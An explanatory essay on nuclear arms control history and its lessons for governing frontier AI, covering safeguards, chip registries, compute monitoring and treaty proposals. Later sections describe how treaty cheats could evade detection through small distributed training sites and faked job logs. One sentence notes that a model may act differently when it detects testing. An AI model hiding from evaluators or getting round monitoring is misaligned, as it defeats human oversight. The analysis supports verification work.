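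Under the plan, the United States would have kept making bombs until the authority existed, then handed over its weapons and plants in stages. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that the American monopoly would disappear anyway and that the plan would only speed this up. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

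Nobody made comparable proposals for other weapons in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the support for international control of nuclear weapons to the shock of Hiroshima, the recent experience of a terrible war and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for it. But many officials backed it only cautiously, and their support did not last.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet refusal

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's atomic energy commission, presented a revised version in June 1946. His version gave private companies a larger role and added penalties for violations, possibly including atomic attack. It also barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons instead.

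| Subject | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of nuclear activity | International authority owns mines and runs all dangerous plants | International authority runs dangerous plants but only licenses or inspects the rest | National governments keep control |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages | Handed over in stages, after a survey of other countries' resources | Destroyed within three months |
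| Violations | No specific penalties | Swift punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law, with the veto kept |

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. It would have had to reveal its uranium resources first, while the United States gave up little. If the Americans then abandoned the process, they would still have their bombs and would know far more about Soviet mines and industry. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

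Most UN members in 1946 were politically closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, so without a veto, a majority could have authorised an attack on the Soviet Union. The international authority would have decided what nuclear work could take place on Soviet territory, and foreigners would have entered a very secretive country to supervise it. The Soviet Union was also well on the way to building its own bomb, which would free it from having to trust anyone.

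Baruch insisted on removing the veto, but this would have made little practical difference. The only serious penalty for a great power was war, and countries willing to fight one would not have needed the Security Council's permission. Gromyko's terms were just as unacceptable to the other side, because the United States would have destroyed its weapons without a dependable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

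In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks faced so many obstacles that removing any one of them would not have led to agreement, though they caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

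### State monopoly in the United States

While these talks continued, Congress decided who would control the technology at home. The army supported an October 1945 bill, but many scientists opposed it because they feared military control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created a civilian commission of five members, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent.

The commission owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. The act also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen had worked it out without government help. Anyone who passed on such information to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

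Congress had some control through a joint committee that the commission had to keep informed. But few outsiders could question what the committee and the commission told them. In 1979 the government used the restricted data rules to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the article was based on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

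The monopoly also gave officials power over dissenting experts. Robert Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance, partly because of his past communist associations, which ended his influence on nuclear policy. The US energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

Secrecy did not stop the technology from spreading. The 1946 act cut off even Britain, which had contributed scientists to the American project. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and run nuclear power stations but kept weapons entirely under government control.

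### The agency, the treaty and the suppliers

In December 1953, President Eisenhower made a much more modest proposal for international control, known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not use it for weapons. It does not own the world's uranium, and at first it inspected only the plants and materials that governments had agreed to put under its supervision.

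The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, widened these inspections. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology, and commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

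A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Without this clause, many governments would probably have refused to join. But the clause lets a country obtain nuclear technology as a member and then leave.

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for selling reactors, fuel and specialised equipment. Controlling these sales is easier than controlling knowledge, because few firms can make the equipment. It also gives the exporters power over other countries. In 2008 they exempted India from their rules, largely at the request of the United States, although India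 still rejected the treaty.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

*Nuclear safeguards* are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They work roughly as follows:

1. A government declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that handle it. Inspectors check that each plant matches its design.
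2. The operator divides the plant into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and periodically takes stock.
3. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
4. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record what happens in between. This means that inspectors do not have to measure everything again.
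5. The agency investigates discrepancies. If it cannot resolve a serious one, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

The central calculation is the *material balance*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If it has only 390 kg, then 10 kg is missing, which is more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

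But the apparent loss of plutonium may be only a measurement error. If measurements of the plant's throughput are uncertain by 1 per cent, they could be off by 80 kg, ten times the amount needed for a bomb. The plant's records could easily show 10 kg missing when none had been stolen, or fail to reveal a theft of that size.

If these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kg, inspectors have to ignore any gap below about 132 kg to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of years. The balance alone would then give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if the thief took at least about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

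Taking stock every month helps, because the plant handles about 667 kg a month and 1 per cent of that is only 6.7 kg. If the errors are independent from month to month, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty for the whole year falls to about 23 kg. But if the same instrument always reads 1 per cent too high, the errors add up to 80 kg again. Monthly balances are therefore better at detecting a sudden theft than a slow one.

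In 2003 Japan's government announced that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at the Tokai plant after about 25 years of operation. It later reduced the figure to 59 kg, mainly by revising its estimates of how much plutonium had ended up in waste, how much had decayed and how much the fuel had originally contained. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

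Inspectors therefore rely heavily on seals and cameras at such plants. Safeguards are much more dependable at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count.

### Undeclared sites and countries that refuse access

A country can account accurately for all the nuclear material it declares and still run a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material. Part of the programme was in other buildings at sites the agency already visited.

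The IAEA responded in 1997 with the *Additional Protocol*, a voluntary agreement that countries can add to their normal safeguards. Countries that accept it must declare more, including uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel and factories that make parts for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. It greatly improves the chance of finding a secret plant, but it cannot prove that a large country has none.

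Inspectors also need the government to let them in. They should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, but Iran has kept them away from its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) puts the last known stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of this isotope in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, so the stockpile could supply about ten bombs.

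In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's stockpile (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Even if inspectors return, they may struggle to establish whether all of it is still there. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but inspectors do not know exactly where it is. They were due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

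Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear facilities were struck again in the war that began in February 2026. Iran is still legally required to admit inspectors, and it has an obvious motive to hide its uranium. But the strikes gave other governments a reason to fear that a site they declare could become a target.

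### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In December 2026, nine countries had them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

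North Korea is the worst failure, because it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Safeguards had exposed the discrepancy, but North Korea refused further access, and other countries were unwilling to go to war over it. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Supplier controls also failed. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

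It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to the low number, because countries that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason not to join. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Alliances are another explanation. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to abandon their weapons programmes. Countries such as Sweden decided against building bombs without having a formal alliance, partly because of the cost and because they doubted that the weapons would make them safer.

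Deterrence may help explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but it does not explain well why so few countries have them, because a government that believes in deterrence has a reason to want its own. Fear of attack has had mixed effects on efforts to build them. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put much more effort into a secret programme.

These explanations are compatible. An ally can threaten to withdraw its protection only if it knows about a secret programme, and inspectors can help it find out. A government is also more likely to give up the bomb if it can see that its neighbours have none. The treaty probably helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low, but it did so while both superpowers wanted their allies not to have nuclear weapons.

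### The rise and fall of arms limits

The treaty did not stop its most powerful members from building more weapons. The number of American and Soviet bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The two countries began to cooperate only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought them close to war. In 1963, they set up a direct communications link and agreed with Britain to ban all nuclear tests except those underground (Woolf, 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*).

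US-Soviet agreements in the 1970s limited missile launchers and missile defences, but not warheads. A country with 1,000 missiles could therefore go from 1,000 warheads to 10,000 by putting ten on each. Treaties from the late 1980s onwards required deep cuts. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. Woolf notes that relations between the two countries had improved by then and that each had decided it needed fewer weapons. So the treaties only partly caused this change in policy, though they also recorded and verified it.

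The last of these agreements, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States had not replied to Russia's offer to keep observing the limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China rejects the idea, according to the German broadcaster DW.

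Neither country now has a legal limit on its nuclear forces. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, warns that without the treaty's exchanges of information, each side may plan for the worst. Much of this exchange had already stopped, because inspections ended in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may be a small sign that China is becoming more flexible. But the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, according to the state news agency Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*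 (2026).

The treaty's members also failed to agree on a final document at their review conference in May 2026, the third failure in a row. A draft said Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping this language, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities.

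The treaty stays in force even when a conference fails to reach agreement, and earlier conferences failed too, so the conference president, Do Hung Viet, may have been too gloomy when he called the failure "disastrous for this regime". *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that a single regional dispute caused each of the last three deadlocks, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such disputes. The inspectors' absence from Iran and the end of New START are more serious, because they remove information and limits that governments relied on.

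### The privilege of the five

The treaty gives five states a legal status that no other country can gain. They accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose, and they have never agreed on a date for giving up their weapons. They are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, which decides how to punish countries that break the treaty. Any of them can veto a penalty against itself or an ally. The Soviet Union thus kept the power to block penalties, which Baruch had wanted to remove.

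India has long argued that this amounts to "nuclear apartheid". Many other governments accepted the treaty but became frustrated with the slow pace of disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Defenders of the NPT reply that it did not create the inequality, because the five nuclear states already had their weapons. Without the treaty, there would probably have been more nuclear states, not none. Smaller countries gained security too, because the treaty made their neighbours less likely to build bombs. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, led the early campaign for such a treaty at the UN. This is a good defence of the 1968 bargain, but a weaker defence of an arrangement with no end date. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, which deprived the non-nuclear states of much of their leverage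 over disarmament.

Nuclear weapons also give a country less power over others than their destructiveness suggests. The United States had a monopoly until 1949, but Secretary of State James Byrnes found that it did not help him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no better than others at forcing opponents to meet their demands. A threat to destroy a city over a minor dispute is hard to believe. The weapons are much more useful for preventing an invasion, a protection Ukraine lacked when Russia attacked it, having given up the Soviet arsenal on its soil.

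### The bomb and the presidency

Within the United States, the president may have gained the most power. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project became a model for government without consent. The project cost about $2 billion, but only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Soviet spies knew what the project was making, but most of its workers did not.

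Wills thinks these habits became permanent. If the country could face destruction within minutes, one person had to be ready to respond at any time, and that person needed secret information, secret agencies and the freedom to act without delay. Presidents then claimed similar powers in matters that had little to do with nuclear weapons, such as covert operations and undeclared wars.

An American president can order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the defence secretary. Officers are supposed to refuse an illegal order, but their training emphasises checking that an order is authentic rather than judging whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

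Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, makes a more radical argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and fighting a conventional war takes large numbers of soldiers. Citizens can therefore resist a war through their representatives or by refusing to fight. But nuclear weapons let one leader kill millions with the help of very few people. Scarry concludes that they are incompatible with democratic government and that citizens should demand their abolition.

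Critics of these arguments point out that presidential power grew long before 1945, especially during the Civil War, the Depression and the two world wars. Congress has not declared war since 1942, but presidents fought in Korea and Vietnam with conventional armies, so the bomb cannot be the whole explanation. Governments without nuclear weapons have also built up intelligence agencies and classified a great deal of information.

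Presidential control also began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express permission. If control had stayed with the generals, more people could have started a nuclear war, and voters could not have removed them. This justifies giving the final say to civilians, though not to only one of them.

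Nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing a country, which is the strongest evidence against Scarry's word "monarchy". A president cannot use them to collect taxes, arrest opponents or win an election. Richard Nixon had the authority to launch thousands of warheads in August 1974, but he had to resign when he lost the support of Congress. Britain, France, India and Israel have also continued to replace their leaders through elections.

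So Wills and Scarry are most convincing about decisions on war and secrecy, where the president's power did become exceptionally hard to check. Congress could reduce that power without abolishing the weapons. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced a bill to do this in 2016, but Congress has never passed it. The bill would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The president could still respond alone to a nuclear attack, when there might be only minutes to decide.

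## What carries over from nuclear control to AI

Supporters of international control of AI often want to base it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Parts of the IAEA's system could work for AI, because frontier training needs advanced chips that very few factories can make. But a finished model is far easier to copy than a bomb, and the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

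### Comparing the two technologies

| Part | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Is AI easier or harder to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Easier at the factory, harder once millions of chips are in ordinary use |
| Visible facility | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Data centres that draw a lot of power and give off heat | Easier for the largest sites, harder for small ones |
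| What spreads | Weapons that take years to build | Model weights, which anyone with access can copy | Much harder |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine and research | Uses in almost every industry | Harder |
| Ownership | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies | Harder, though companies leave more records |
| Danger threshold | A nearly fixed amount of material | An amount of compute that falls as algorithms improve | Harder |

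The supply of new chips is the best argument for comparing AI with nuclear control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. Inspectors can also count chips one by one, unlike plutonium dissolved in a tank. Plutonium stays usable for generations, but chips become outdated within years, so a country that lost access to new ones would gradually fall behind.

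AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that chips are much harder to withhold than fissile material. Smugglers have reportedly taken many Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones, which would end the control a few American allies now have over the supply. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind", but he was defending his government's export controls.

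Chip controls matter less once a model exists. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, note that nuclear material leaves measurable traces that can expose secret work. Copying software leaves no comparable traces. An agency that controlled every new chip could limit who trained the next frontier model, but it could do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

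Restricting AI would sacrifice more civilian benefits than restricting nuclear technology does. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and some countries have given it up. Few governments would give up AI, which their hospitals, banks and armies want to use.

Private ownership also complicates inspection. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. A government that owns its country's reactors can agree to open them to inspectors, but it would have to compel AI companies to reveal their methods to foreigners. However, companies apply for building permits, report to investors and employ people who change jobs, so a large project may be harder to hide in a company than in a secret state programme.

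### Where the dangerous uses begin

Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. AI has no such line, because the same model could help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes this account of nuclear history in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She writes that most proliferation crises were disagreements about where the line was. Governments drew it through political, legal and technical negotiations, and chose the safeguards they could agree on, even when others would have been harder to evade. Iran, for example, calls its enrichment peaceful, but the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

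Röhrlich is right that governments could negotiate a limit for AI too. But a limit on uranium enrichment will mean much the same in 20 years, while a limit of 10^26 operations will allow a much more capable model each year. Negotiators would have to keep revising the AI limit, which is the most contentious part of the agreement.

AI Frontiers adds that even the oldest type of nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes it less urgent to stop a country from building a model that is well behind the frontier. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic would remain dangerous after better models appeared.

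The critics also doubt that governments have enough reason to act. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do. AI models have since broken into real organisations' computers, but the harm they have caused is nowhere near that of Hiroshima. Röhrlich warns against assuming that a disaster leads quickly to control, since governments took more than a decade after 1945 to create the IAEA.

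### How small a forbidden training run could be

The number of chips a training run needs is

N = C / (r × t)

where C is the total number of operations, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If algorithms become six times as efficient, which may take only a year, about 5,400 chips can produce the same result.

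Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that each H100 draws about 1.6 kW, including its server and cooling. At that rate, 32,000 chips draw about 51 megawatts and 5,400 draw less than nine. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but might miss smaller ones. A year of progress could therefore make a forbidden run small enough that satellites might miss it.

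Algorithms would improve more slowly if a treaty also restricted research. Parshall cites an assumed rate of 50 per cent a year, at which the run would stay above 10 megawatts for about four years instead of 11 months. But restricting research means monitoring scientists as well as machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and includes loss of privacy among the drawbacks. The American rules on nuclear secrets show how extensive such controls can be.

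A cheat could also divide the work between many buildings. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates so often that developers want them in one place. In *distributed training*, each group of chips works on its own copy of the model for a while before exchanging updates with the others. Parshall calls these groups "islands" and considers some with only 16 chips, which is the largest cluster that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. 5,400 chips would make about 340 such islands, ignoring the extra compute that distributed training requires.

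Even a 16-chip island would use as much electricity as about 20 American homes, day and night. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed, so an island with its own meter would stand out. Electricity companies have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, each using roughly 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

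An island could hide behind the meter of a factory or office that uses far more power. But using more sites makes it more likely that inspectors will find one. If they visit a random 1 per cent of the buildings that could hide an island, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding any particular island, but if there are 340, they have about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^340) of finding at least one. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need about as many inspections as its workplace safety agency carries out now, roughly 30,000 a year.

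These results depend on the government wanting to find cheats. A state running its own secret project could falsify the electricity data or keep inspectors away from the buildings. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

### What inspectors could check

| Check | How it would work | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Manufacturers report each new chip, and owners report where it goes | Smuggled chips, chips sold before the registry began, and what any chip is doing |
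| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors count chips, install cameras and measure power and network traffic | Undeclared sites and well-disguised work at declared ones |
| Training records | Developers keep the data, settings and saved versions of each model, and inspectors repeat parts of the run | Runs that nobody declared, and dangerous abilities that the records do not reveal |

A registry would have to be extremely accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific data centres. A registry that missed 0.1 per cent of the chips would leave out about 20,000, almost four times as many as the smaller training run needs. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

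Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. That claim would be suspicious, but a careful cheat would choose a more plausible one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that data-centre operators could probably fake a simple log of the jobs they had run. A full training record is harder to fake, because inspectors can repeat part of the run and check whether they get the same weights.

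Full records of training runs would contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, and governments would be even more reluctant to open military projects to inspection. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that a cyber weapon may become useless once an opponent knows about it, unlike explosives, which still work after an inspector has counted them. Inspectors might avoid revealing secrets by using equipment that reports only whether a training run broke the rules, though both sides would have to trust the equipment.

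None of these checks would reliably catch someone using a stolen or downloaded model, because running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training the model.

### An international agency and a bargain over access

OpenAI's Sam Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an agency like the IAEA for AI in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the idea by pointing out that the IAEA also began modestly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its powers grew over several decades. This history suggests that an agency with limited powers can become stronger, but AI may become far more capable before an AI agency has had time to develop.

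*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an IAEA for AI could copy the agency's structure without its "epistemic foundation". IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material and analyse samples, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. Evaluators can test for particular abilities, though a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

An AI agency would also have to start with the countries that the IAEA inspects least. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that intrusive nuclear monitoring applies largely to regional powers, and that the great powers have not accepted anything similar. The United States and China have most of the AI compute and develop the leading models, so an agency that did not inspect them would miss most of the danger.

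The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggests a similar bargain for AI. Countries that accepted controls on chips and large training runs would get easier access to very capable models for peaceful work. Carl Robichaud, who funds nuclear security projects, doubts this would be much of an incentive, because companies already want to sell AI everywhere.

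Robichaud's objection has weakened since 2023. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using Fable 5, which showed that a willing seller does not guarantee access. But good open-weight models reduce the value of the bargain, since a country can download one without promising anything. The bargain would be most attractive for new models well ahead of any open-weight model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

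*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, does not rely on great powers agreeing to limits. It expects them to threaten each other's AI projects instead. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could dominate its rivals or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.
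2. Rivals would therefore try to stop a project that seemed close to success. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and go as far as bombing data centres.
3. A large AI project is hard to hide and easy to damage.
4. If each state expects its rivals to sabotage such a project, none has much to gain from starting one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. They combine it with controls on chips and model weights to keep AI away from terrorists, and with investment in domestic chip production.

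This strategy only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this strategy requires a state to sabotage its rival before the rival succeeds. It is closer to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, which backfired. The state also has to know when its rival is getting close, but AI may improve gradually, without any event as obvious as a nuclear test.

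Shrinking training runs weaken the third step in the argument. A missile can destroy a data centre with 32,000 chips, but not copies of the weights or methods stored elsewhere. If training moved to hundreds of small sites, an attacker might have to bomb ordinary buildings in cities. Sabotage might still delay a project that needed an enormous number of chips, and that delay could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate.

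### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants governments to stop its development by treaty. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. An international technical body would continuously monitor how owners used these clusters. People could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, but if the body could not verify that chips were doing only permitted work, their owners would have to switch them off.

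MIRI's draft does more than most proposals to address falling thresholds. It sets a very low limit and restricts research that would make training more efficient. The limit would be very intrusive, because 16 H100s fit in two standard servers. Universities and medium-sized companies would have to register machines that are nowhere near the frontier.

The political obstacle is even greater. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of great powers agreeing to limit an important weapon that had no substitute. The superpowers did limit missile defences in the 1970s, but both still had missiles to deter an attack. Halting the development of superintelligence would require great powers to give up something they may expect to decide future wars. They might agree if they came to believe nobody could control it, because winning the race would then give them no advantage.

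### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Until the two governments agree on a definition, either can decide that its own accident does not count.

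Xi Jinping said at his summit with Trump that AI development should always remain "under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

In November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could help both sides without either having to reveal its model weights. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.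 In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), which is much narrower.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. An officer who approved 1,000 targets an hour would be involved in every decision but would have only 3.6 seconds for each. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

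These steps resemble the beginning of nuclear arms control more than its later treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963 but did not limit their missiles until 1972. Klyman and Piliero recommend another Cold War precedent, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how the two navies behaved without limiting their ships. A similar agreement could require each country to notify the other before a large training run.

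### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
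- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement includes no limit on compute and no penalty for countries that ignore the compact. The compact is therefore easier to accept than MIRI's treaty but much less able to stop a determined government. It is closer to what Afina and Lewis preferred, which was an international body that gathers evidence, like the UN's climate panel, rather than one modelled on the IAEA. The United States could still be an obstacle, because it has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

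### Recognised holders and excluded states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave five states special status. An AI treaty could create a similar group without naming anyone. If governments banned training above a certain size from 2028, American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, along with their chips and experienced staff. A country without a frontier model by then could never legally catch up.

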